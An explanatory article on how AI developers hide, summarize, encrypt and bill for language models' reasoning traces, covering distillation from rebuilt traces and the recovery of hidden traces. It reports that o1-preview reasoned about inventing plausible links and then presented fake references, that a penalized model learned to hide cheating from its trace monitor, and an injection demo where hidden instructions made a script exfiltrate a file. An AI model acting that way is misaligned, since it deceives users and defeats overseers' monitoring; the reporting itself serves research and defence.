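# Hidden and visible reasoning in deployed AI models, and what changes when a model can read its own earlier reasoning

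## What a reasoning trace is and who can read it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working is ordinary prose, with sums or code where needed, and may include plans, false starts and corrections. Researchers call it a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. An early example is o1-preview, from September 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the system card for the o1 models that the model could produce a long chain of thought before responding, and that ChatGPT users would see a summarized version.

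Developers decide who may read this text and whether the model gets it back when the conversation continues. These decisions are easy to confuse, because a person who can't see the reasoning may assume it's gone, even though it often remains. Why it remains depends on what a model has to work with when it produces a word.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as a short word, part of a long word, a digit, or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes about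 500 rounds.

In each round the model uses its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training fixed, and a conversation doesn't change them. The context is all the text before the next token, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the results of any tools, and whatever the model has written so far in the present reply. The model has no separate memory of the conversation. A chat feels continuous because the software gives the model the transcript again on every turn. A turn is one user message and everything the model does until it has finished replying. The transcript gets a little longer each time, up to a maximum length called the context window, which is 131,072 tokens for gpt-oss.

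Written working helps because once the model has put down an intermediate result, every later token can draw on it. Developers train models to exploit this through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever kinds of output score well. With gpt-oss, a keyword in the instructions sets the reasoning level to low, medium or high, and a higher level makes the trace longer on average. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the larger gpt-oss model scored 56.3% at the low level and 95.8% at the high one, with the same weights and no tools. At the high level, the smaller model averaged over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem.

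### A trace in the gpt-oss format

OpenAI published the format that gpt-oss uses, so anyone can see where the trace ends and the answer begins. In an example from OpenAI's guide to the format, a user asks, "What is 2 + 2?" The model's reply is a single run of tokens. It opens with a marker and the word "analysis", followed by the trace: "User asks: 'What is 2 + 2?' Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." A marker closes this message, and more markers open a second one, labeled "final", which contains the answer, "2 + 2 = 4." The software stops when it reaches the last marker.

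The guide also prints that reply as the list of 36 numbers, or tokens, that the machine handles. Eighteen are the trace, eight are the answer, and the other ten are markers and labels. The digit 2 is encoded as 17 in both the trace and the answer. The tokens in the trace count as reasoning only because they come after the label "analysis".

OpenAI calls these labels channels. A third channel, "commentary", carries most calls to outside tools. A small program called a parser reads the tokens as they arrive, tracks which channel is open, and sends the text to the matching stream. The application can then display the "final" stream and log, summarize, show, or discard the "analysis" stream.

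Software hides the reasoning after the model has produced it. The model's part is to put its working in the right channel, which the blog post *What Is Reasoning* calls "a learned convention". The model card describes channels as marking the "intended visibility" of each message, and "intended" is accurate because models don't always follow the convention. The blog post reports that some older models, with their reasoning mode switched off, put their working into a command-line tool, in commands that did nothing except hold the text.

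### The trace, the activations and the cache

A trace is text that a person can read, but the model produces that text by computing with numbers that are much harder to interpret. As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and each layer changes them. In the larger gpt-oss model, the list is 2,880 numbers long and there are 36 layers, which comes to more than 100,000 numbers for one token, not counting what each layer computes internally. OpenAI described activations as "large blocks of illegible numbers", from which researchers had managed to extract only simple concepts. The 2024 system card treated it as an open question whether the trace accurately reports what the activations were doing.

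There is one more store of numbers, and it can look like a hidden memory. Attention is the step in which the model's work on one token draws on the tokens before it. In each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To process token $t$, it compares that token's query with the key of each token up to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

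$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives it. Only the newest query enters this sum, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, but each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them each time. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), the model first reads the whole input in one pass and fills the cache, then produces one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it at each step.

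The cache holds two lists of numbers per token in every layer, which can take up 136 kilobytes per token in a model with 4 billion parameters. It grows with the conversation and stays in memory between tokens. One could reasonably suspect that this much data includes something the transcript doesn't.

The cached keys and values hold no information beyond the text, because they are computed from it by fixed arithmetic and the same text always gives the same result. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token to remove randomness, and the two outputs were identical in every model. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding a key also requires the token's position inside the window. The models were small,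 with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the result follows from how a transformer (the standard design for language models) is built and doesn't depend on size. In ordinary use, the software picks tokens partly at random, but the tokens it picks become part of the text. A closed developer could in principle use an undisclosed design with its own memory, but the published designs keep no information beyond the text.

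When the software deletes a trace from the context, the trace's keys and values are deleted too. The model computed the keys and values of its visible answer while the trace was still in place, so those partly depend on the trace. If the software reused them on the next turn, a little of the deleted reasoning would remain. But a cache is valid only for the exact text that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, dropping a piece of reasoning changes the cached text from that point onward. The model therefore has to process the answer again, this time without the trace.

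Deleting a trace therefore removes everything in it that the visible text doesn't also contain. In another example from the same page, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace contains the steps of Euclid's algorithm, with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. Suppose the visible reply were just "21" and the software then deleted the trace. If the user asked for the first remainder, the model could divide again and get 147, but it would be recalculating the number, not remembering it. The difference hardly matters for arithmetic. It matters a good deal if the trace held an arbitrary choice, such as the secret word in a guessing game, because the model can't work out that choice again.

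### Four readers

The most obvious reader of a trace is the user, who may want to check the answer or find out where it went wrong. Often the user reaches the model through an application built by another company, which may see more of the trace than the user does. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that whoever runs the model gets the raw trace, for analysis and safety research, but shouldn't show it to end users, since it might contain harmful content or reveal the application's private instructions.

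The developer's monitoring system, usually another model, can also read the trace. For o1-preview, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in the traces and answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and it flagged 0.79% of them. In one example, a user asked for more references about brownies. In the trace, the model noted that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and "should format plausible ones". Its answer then listed links that didn't exist, with no hint that it had made them up. OpenAI described the monitor as rudimentary (92% accurate on a small internal test set), but it could read the traces themselves, which ChatGPT's users could see only in summary.

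A competitor can also collect a model's outputs and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic warns that models trained this way can pick up capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. Developers hide traces partly to prevent distillation. Because a competitor can open an account like anybody else, a developer who wants to keep the raw trace from rivals more or less has to keep it from customers as well.

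The fourth reader is the same model on a later turn. It reads the old trace as tokens in its context, like any other text, and a developer can give it this access without giving it to anyone else. Anthropic, for example, sends the full trace to the customer as an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer's software stores and sends back but can't read. According to Anthropic's *preserved thinking*, when the block comes back, the system for recent models checks that nobody has altered the earlier conversation and that the current model has permission to read the block. On Anthropic's own service, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5.5's traces, but not vice versa.

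### Hidden and forgotten

A reasoning trace is hidden if the developer's system stores or processes it without showing the user all of it, and forgotten if the model no longer has it in its context. Either can happen without the other.

OpenAI never returns the text of its GPT-5.6 models' reasoning to the customer, but by default the models get the available reasoning from earlier turns back in their context. OpenAI's sample code uses the later GPT-6.1 Sol with the same behaviour switched on. It first asks the model to inspect some software and identify the likely bug, then asks it to fix the bug. On the second request, the model can read the reasoning from its inspection. The customer can't read that reasoning but still pays for it, because the hidden tokens count as output. They also take up space in the context window.

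DeepSeek's service does the reverse. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the user receives the full trace alongside the answer, but if the model hasn't called a tool, the trace doesn't enter the context of the next turn. The user can then reread reasoning that the model no longer has. An earlier version of the service, described in DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model*, was stricter. Customers had to remove the trace from the history themselves, and a request that still contained it returned an error.

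Both companies also supply an example of the remaining combinations.

| | Model gets earlier traces back | Model does not get them back |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees the trace** | DeepSeek, when the model has called a tool | DeepSeek, when it has not |
| **User does not see the trace** | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by default | OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6, by default |

Whether the customer can see the reasoning is independent of whether the model can read it later, and this is clearest where a developer offers a setting for one of them. OpenAI has a setting that controls whether a supported model reads its reasoning from earlier turns, and the customer can't see any of that reasoning under either option. Anthropic has a setting that controls whether the customer gets a summary of the trace or a blank, and the full trace goes back to the model in encrypted form either way.

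Reasoning that a model has "forgotten" may also still exist. When OpenAI's setting leaves out reasoning from earlier turns, that reasoning can stay in the stored conversation, outside the model's context, and a later request can bring it back in.

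## Why developers hide reasoning, and the case for showing it

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and explained the same day why it hides the model's reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" and that it didn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and hoped to offset some of them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its developer service, but the same reasons still come up, and some justify more secrecy than others.

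### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning but did not explain it. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. This purely commercial explanation is almost certainly right.

OpenAI said more about wanting to monitor the trace for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes what it would write if nobody objected to it. If training rewards polite, rule-abiding traces, the model will learn to produce them whatever it goes on to do, and the monitor will have nothing to find. OpenAI therefore concluded that it couldn't train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace. Its later experiments support the worry. OpenAI's *Detecting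 misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model penalized for traces that revealed cheating learned to cheat without revealing it.

This is an argument for leaving the trace alone, which a developer could do and still publish it. It supports hiding the trace only indirectly. An unedited trace will sometimes contain rude, alarming or dangerous text. If users can see that text they'll complain, and the easiest way to stop the complaints is to train the text away. Hiding the trace prevents the complaints, so the developer isn't tempted to do that.

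Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them in the trace, which sounds a lot like training policy compliance onto the trace. Perhaps OpenAI meant that it taught the model to consult the rules while working, but didn't penalize traces for unpleasant content. It didn't explain the difference, even though the value of the monitoring depends on it.

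Another worry is that raw traces would show users unfiltered content. For example, a trace might include details of a weapon that the model leaves out of its answer because they are dangerous. But a developer can deal with this by filtering. In March 2025 OpenAI itself suggested that a separate model could summarize or sanitize traces for users. It had already done something similar with o1, training the model that wrote the summaries to avoid forbidden content. On a standard set of harmful requests, only 0.06% of completions had a summary with forbidden content that the answer lacked.

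The remaining reason to hide reasoning is user experience. Raw traces can be tedious, and *What Is Reasoning* describes those of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as long and confusing. That is a good reason to put the trace behind a button, but a weak reason to withhold it from users who want to read it.

### What developers disclosed after o1

The first prominent alternative came four months later, when DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with o1 and published the weights under the permissive MIT license (DeepSeek, 2025). Customers could also get the chain of thought through DeepSeek's API, according to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

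OpenAI moved slightly in the same direction in February 2025, when it gave users of its o3-mini model fuller summaries of its reasoning. A representative told the news site eWeek that the raw trace remained hidden because it was "hard to understand" (*OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). In an extra step for the new summaries, the model reviewed the raw trace, removed unsafe content, simplified difficult ideas and translated the result into the user's language. Some users were unimpressed. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes a post complaining that it was "still a summary and not real CoT". eWeek also reports that users who had tried to trick o1 into revealing its full trace were threatened with a ban.

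Anthropic went further the same month, announcing in *Claude’s extended thinking* (February 24, 2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its raw reasoning. Anthropic thought this would help people understand and check the model's answers. It also said that its researchers had caught possible deception by comparing what a model wrote in its trace with what it told the user, and that the traces were interesting to read.

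Anthropic listed several reservations in the announcement. It had not given the trace the character training it gives Claude's answers, because it wanted the model to have as much freedom as possible in working out a problem. Users might therefore find the trace cold or see half-formed ideas in it. The trace might not reflect the model's real reasons, and people trying to get around the safeguards could study it to plan better attacks. Anthropic also suggested, "much more speculatively", that a model that learned in training that others would see its reasoning might reason less predictably or hide some of it. The company called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show the trace in later models. It encrypted any seriously harmful part of a trace and showed the user a notice instead.

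Anthropic accepted much of OpenAI's case for leaving the trace alone and showed the trace anyway, which suggests that a developer can do the first without hiding the trace. Notably, Anthropic didn't mention competitors among its reservations.

The experiment was short. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic had a smaller model summarize the longer traces. At first this made little difference to most users, because only about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary, and developers who wanted the full traces could sign up for a "Developer Mode". The documentation at the time, quoted by Willison, gave the reason as "preventing misuse", which could cover attacks on the safeguards, copying by rivals, or both. By October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, customers had to contact the sales team to get full traces from Claude 4 models, although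 Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned them to everyone.

By July 2026, Anthropic was telling customers that they only ever see a summary of the raw trace, and even the summary is now often off by default. That default began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to documentation from Vercel, a web hosting company. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the same default for Claude Opus 5. In about a year and a half, Anthropic went from showing everyone the raw text to showing a summary only on request.

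OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's commercial services now typically show only the final answer and a short summary of the reasoning (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*). DeepSeek still returns the full trace. Developers of open-weight models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, can't hide the trace from the person who runs the model, because that person's computer produces every token.

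### How a rival learns from a trace

In distillation, the model that supplies the text is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. For each question $x$, the student reads the teacher's text one token at a time and predicts the next token. Its error is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p_S(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the teacher's $i$-th token and $p_S$ is the probability that the student gave it. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum smaller.

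A student model trained only on a teacher's answers learns what to conclude but gets little help with how to get there. Adding the teacher's reasoning traces gives it practice at every intermediate step, including how to set up the problem and when to check the result. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues used, R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, so a typical trace trains the student on thousands of token predictions.

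Training on another model's output can produce impressive results for the money. DeepSeek used R1 to train six smaller models and said in its release notes that the two largest were on par with OpenAI's o1-mini. Another, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some mathematics tests, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. DeepSeek's license expressly allows customers to train on R1's output. A company that keeps its best model private sees this differently, because it pays for the expensive reinforcement learning and a rival can then get many of the benefits for the price of ordinary use.

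In February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Anthropic said it worried that copies can lack the original's safeguards, which makes distillation partly a safety matter. But this concern supports hiding reasoning traces only if hiding them prevents the copying.

### Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries

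In 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether someone who can see only a model's answers and summaries could write plausible reasoning traces to go with them, and whether a student model would learn from these substitutes. They call the method Trace Inversion.

The would-be copier starts with a model whose traces are visible. This model can be much weaker than the target. The copier gives it questions from a public collection and stores its traces and answers, then has another model summarize each trace in the style of the target's summaries. This produces thousands of examples with a known question, summary, answer and full trace. The copier uses them to train an "inversion model", which takes the question, summary and answer and writes out the trace.

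Next, the copier sends new questions to the target, collects its answers and summaries, and runs them through the inversion model. One question gives the vectors $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (-3, 2)$ and asks for the $k$ that makes $ka + b$ parallel to $a - 3b$. The target's summary was little more than a plan to compute the two vectors and set up a proportion, and its answer was a few lines of algebra ending in $k = -1/3$. The inversion model turned these into a long monologue that explains why parallel vectors must be multiples of each other and later includes a double-check ("Wait, let me check"). The copier then trains the student on the invented trace followed by the target's real answer.

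Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial OpenAI model that hides its traces. They asked it 10,000 questions for $173.28. They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared several kinds of training text. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and on JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. "Weak model" means the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

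| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak model's help | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
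| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's help | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

Training on rebuilt traces raised Llama's score on MATH500 from 42.1% to 52.4%, a gain of about 10 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasize comparisons with students trained on answers and summaries, such as Llama's 16.4%. That baseline is very flattering, because training on answers and summaries badly damaged the students. With the weak model's help, the gains over an untrained student were between 0.2 and 6.2 points. Neither student improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

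The rows for R1 are also less alarming than they might seem, because a copier who has R1 can train on its free traces directly. In this experiment, that worked about as well as training on rebuilt GPT-5.4 mini traces. Qwen did better with the rebuilt traces on MATH500 and equally well on JEEBench, while Llama did worse with them on both. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally capable, and expect the method to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces are available. The study didn't test that case, which is the one developers care about most.

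The study does show that a model can learn from an invented trace. Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as a target and pretended that its traces were hidden, which let them compare rebuilt traces with the real ones. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised Qwen from 28.3% to 43.7%. Traces rebuilt with the weak model's help raised it to 36.3%, about half the gain. On MATH500, rebuilt traces gave Llama slightly less than half the improvement that real ones did. Rebuilt text doesn't have to match the original closely to be useful for training. It can even be better, because the inversion model already has the answer and tends to skip the dead ends.

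On this evidence, hiding traces makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. Withholding the summaries as well helps only slightly. When the copier had R1's help but no summaries, the students scored 2 to 5 points lower on these tests than they did with summaries. More questions also improved the copier's results, with an increase from 5,000 to 15,000 raising Qwen's score on MATH500 from 67.0% to 80.8%. A developer who wants to stop distillation therefore has to look at who is sending it large numbers of questions, even if it hides traces. It also has to worry about leaks, since other researchers have extracted traces from closed models more directly.

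### What users and researchers lose

If hiding reasoning gives limited protection, its drawbacks matter more. The most immediate is that it makes debugging harder. Willison objected on the day of o1's release that he could no longer see how the model had handled his instructions, although he would have to pay for the hidden tokens. Anthropic's customers have a similar problem. Responses include a count of the billed tokens that were reasoning, according to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, but customers can't read those tokens to judge whether they were worth paying for.

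A visible trace can reveal doubt that the answer leaves out. In an example from o1's system card, a user asked o1-preview for a word that fit six clues about a set of board games. In the trace, the model settled on "Magic", noted that it couldn't be sure, and considered "Battle" and "Hope". Its answer presented "Magic" with an explanation and no sign of doubt. Only 0.02% of the answers OpenAI checked were of this kind, but a user who got one would have been much better off with the trace.

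Hidden reasoning matters more when a model acts on someone's behalf. Patrick McCanna complained that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can't produce a record of the reasoning behind their own agent's actions. They can log the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. If it deletes the wrong files, the log will show the deletion but not the misunderstanding that led to it. The same gap would matter to someone whose loan application was rejected by an automated system. The developer's servers may have handled text that bears directly on the decision, but the applicant can't read that text when contesting it.

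Anthropic has warned, however, that there is "no specific reason" why a trace must accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. A trace could give a respectable reason for a decision that had another cause, and the applicant might be worse off for believing it. So a trace shouldn't settle a dispute, but it can still show that the model misread a date or used the wrong person's income, and those are often the errors people most need to find.

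The reply also conflicts with how the developers who make it use traces themselves. OpenAI's case for monitoring began with the words "Assuming it is faithful and legible", and in 2026 *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still listed trace monitoring among the company's layers of protection. If traces are informative enough for the developer to rely on, they are informative enough for others to study. A monitor that reads a hundred thousand traces can tolerate some misleading ones more easily than a person relying on one trace to make one decision. That small difference is a reason to explain the limits of traces to users, but not to withhold traces from researchers, who would also read them in bulk.

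Without access to reasoning traces, researchers have to trust many of the developers' claims. For example, they couldn't check OpenAI's figures on deception by o1-preview because only OpenAI had the traces. Researchers can study open-weight models instead, but what they find may not hold for closed ones. It can also be hard to tell whether displayed reasoning is the original trace or a summary. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one commenter guessed that Anthropic mostly wasn't summarizing Claude's traces, because they read so naturally. Within months, Anthropic's documentation described the displayed text as always a summary. The commenter may have been right at the time, but nobody could confirm that from the text alone.

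Hiding reasoning also affects how people build software. Under OpenAI's older programming interface, customers keep the conversation themselves and send it back with each request, which doesn't work well when they aren't allowed to see the model's reasoning. Sean Goedecke argued that OpenAI promotes its newer Responses API as simpler and more flexible when it is really a workaround for this problem. He didn't object to OpenAI hiding the reasoning, but he wanted the company to be open about the drawbacks.

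### Access for outside evaluators

Showing reasoning traces to outside evaluators is much easier to justify than showing them to everybody, the option most of this debate assumes. These evaluators are research groups or public bodies that test models under an agreement with the developer and don't sell competing models, so almost none of the reasons for hiding traces from the public apply to them.

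Keeping the trace free of pressure limits what the developer may reward in training, but it doesn't require hiding traces from an evaluator who only reads them, because reading doesn't reward anything. A developer could respond to an embarrassing report by training the model to write nicer traces, but it could respond to its own monitor's findings the same way. Anthropic's speculation that models might learn to hide reasoning they expect others to read also applies when the readers are the developer's staff.

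Unfiltered content is not a reason to deny outside evaluators access to raw traces either. According to OpenAI, the outside testers who examined o1 before its release already worked on subjects such as cybersecurity and attack planning. Evaluators are also unlikely to use a trace to plan attacks on the safeguards, except as part of their testing. These safety concerns support withholding raw traces from the general public, or filtering them first, but developers can still give full access to people they have vetted.

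Only the commercial reason favors withholding traces from all outsiders, because any copy outside the company might reach a rival. But even that reason mostly supports setting conditions on access. A developer can require confidentiality, limit the number of traces, or have evaluators read them on the developer's own machines. Anthropic's Developer Mode and its later arrangement through the sales team show that a company can hide traces from most people and still give them to a few outsiders, though both were for customers who needed full traces, and evaluators have a different purpose.

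Anthropic also suggested a compromise in a footnote to its 2025 announcement. A developer might hide the trace by default but train the model to be truthful when asked about its reasoning, and perhaps let it decline some questions. That could help ordinary users a good deal. But someone would need the raw trace to check that the model's account was true. They would also need to choose which traces to read, since an evaluator who sees only the developer's selection still has to trust the developer.

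## What users receive instead of the full trace

Instead of the full reasoning trace, users of a closed model usually get a readable summary and an encrypted reasoning block that only the provider (the company that runs the model) can decrypt. Most users never notice that their software is storing the block.

### Who writes the summaries

According to Anthropic, a second model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and Claude never sees the summaries. They are still often written in the first person, so a statement that uses "I" may be the second model's description of what Claude wrote.

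OpenAI says less about how it produces summaries. Its current guide mentions several "summarizers", some more detailed than others, but doesn't explain what they are. Customers have to ask for a summary, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. Google also leaves summaries off by default, according to its *Gemini thinking*.

OpenAI's guide includes an example in which a customer asks for the capital of France. The answer has six words and the reasoning summary has 74. In the summary, the model calls the question straightforward, considers adding "just a hint of that charm" because Paris is known for its art and culture, and decides to be brief. The customer can't tell whether the model really considered this or the summarizer padded out a short trace. Padding is plausible, since the gpt-oss trace for 2 + 2 was only about ten words long.

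Summaries of longer traces have the opposite problem, because they have to leave out most of the text. Anthropic says its summaries preserve "the key ideas", but a reader looking for a mistake may need a minor detail, such as a misread date. None of the three companies seems to have published a figure for how accurately its summaries reflect the traces. OpenAI did give a figure for o1, but it measured forbidden content in the summaries.

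Between tool calls, some recent Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching. In one example, the model says it has found why a login expires and is about to edit a file. A customer can display these updates and keep the rest of the reasoning hidden. Each update the customer receives is a summary of a longer note.

Sometimes users receive no summary at all. In July 2025, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that more than 90% of requests for a detailed summary came back without one. This is one person's experience with one model, but a customer in this position has few alternatives, since several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

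### How an encrypted reasoning block works

A summary lacks much of what the model would need to pick up its work again, so the provider needs some way to keep the full trace. It could store the trace on its own servers. Often it gives the customer's software an encrypted copy instead:

1. The model writes its trace, followed by an answer or a request to use a tool.
2. The provider encrypts the trace with a secret key and adds an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can calculate without the key.
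3. The customer's software receives the block along with the visible reply, stores it, and sends it back unchanged with the next request.
4. The provider checks the tag, decrypts the trace and puts it in the model's context, if the model is one that reads earlier reasoning.

In symbols, the provider computes

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(n, a, m)$$

where $m$ is the trace, $K$ is the secret key, $n$ is a number used only once, and $a$ is information that doesn't need hiding, such as the name of the model. The results are the encrypted text $c$ and the tag $t$. Decryption returns $m$ if the tag fits everything else and an error if it doesn't.

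Outsiders have had to work out much of this themselves because no provider had described its encryption in detail as of July 2026, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found that the blocks grew when a model did more reasoning and that altering the encrypted part always produced an error. Anthropic calls its version a "signature", but Green found no digital signature in it. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, but only the provider can check the tags in these blocks.

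The first benefit of this design is confidentiality. The customer's software can hold a trace for weeks, but nobody at the customer's company can read it. This also makes it harder for a rival to collect traces for distillation.

Integrity matters because a model reads its old trace as its own work. If a customer could edit the trace, they could add a line saying that the model had already checked the user's permission to open a confidential file, and the model might proceed as if it had. An authentication tag lets the provider reject the altered block. The tag doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. It shows that the block belongs in the current conversation only if the provider includes that in the check.

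The third benefit is that the provider doesn't have to store the conversation. Some customers forbid storage, often because they handle sensitive data. When a customer turns storage off, OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default, so the model can still continue its work on the next request. The provider still has access to the trace while it processes each request, so this only limits how long it keeps the data.

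Encryption hides the words of a trace but not its length, which can reveal information even if nobody breaks the encryption. Green gave a model a secret, told it never to reveal it, and then worked out the secret from how long the model spent reasoning. Either the size of the encrypted block or the time the model took to reply was enough.

### The August 2026 recovery of hidden traces

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported recovering hidden traces from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had no original traces to check against, so they compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. Across 120 programming problems, the two were usually close. This is good evidence that the recovered text is roughly right, though it can't confirm every word.

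The most important result for ordinary users is that encrypted reasoning blocks can expose private information. Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and those logs can include these blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services.

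Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a session has many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one real sensitive item. Some of the personal information belonged to invented people in test scenarios, but real users' sessions contained 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. A language model did the labeling, so these counts are probably not exact, and the study's totals vary with what it includes. In one count, limited to real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

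A user who deletes a password from the visible text of a log before publishing it can leave a second copy in the hidden reasoning, which the user can't see. Asking an agent to remove private details from a project can make this worse, because the model may list those details in its hidden reasoning to keep track of them. In one case, a model reasoned about which access keys to delete before the user published some code, and this left a new copy of the keys in its trace.

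The user can't edit an encrypted block, so the only safe option is to delete it before sharing a log. Continuing a session from a stranger's log carries a different risk. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an encrypted block can contain hidden instructions, which a model may follow. In their demonstration, a user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script also uploaded the presentation to an outside server, and nothing in the visible conversation would have warned the user.

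The researchers notified the three providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing, and they deleted the secrets they had found. All the providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked. Green had already reported related weaknesses in May. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results, while Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable but still urged both companies, rightly in hindsight, to tighten their encryption.

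Both companies have since restricted where a block will work. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic acknowledges that blocks can contain private information that people won't see when they inspect a transcript, and says this restriction helps protect blocks that are shared or leaked. OpenAI discards reasoning that comes back from a different organization. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also discards reasoning if the customer's software identifies a different end user or has edited the earlier conversation.

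These checks make blocks safer, but they can't make them fully secret. The model has to read the decrypted trace to continue from it, so there is always a chance that someone will get the model to reveal it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call the blocks "semi-hidden" and warn users not to treat them as confidential storage. They suggest that providers keep traces on their own servers and give customers only a reference number. That would keep the blocks out of public logs, but providers would have to store much more data, and customers who forbid storage couldn't use this option.

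### Paying for text nobody can read

Anthropic charges for the full hidden reasoning trace rather than the shorter summary, and hiding the summary doesn't reduce the price. Google also adds thinking tokens to output tokens when it bills, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes. If an OpenAI model reaches its token limit while it is still thinking, the response is incomplete, and the customer can pay for the reasoning without getting an answer.

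The cost of the output is

$$B = p\,(n_{\text{answer}} + n_{\text{reasoning}})$$

where $p$ is the price per token. The customer can count the tokens in the answer but has to take the provider's word for the reasoning. Suppose a model costs \$20 per million output tokens and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of 500 tokens. The output costs 21 cents, and 20 of those pay for text the customer never sees. If the provider overstated the reasoning by a fifth, it would collect another 4 cents, or \$40,000 over a million such requests.

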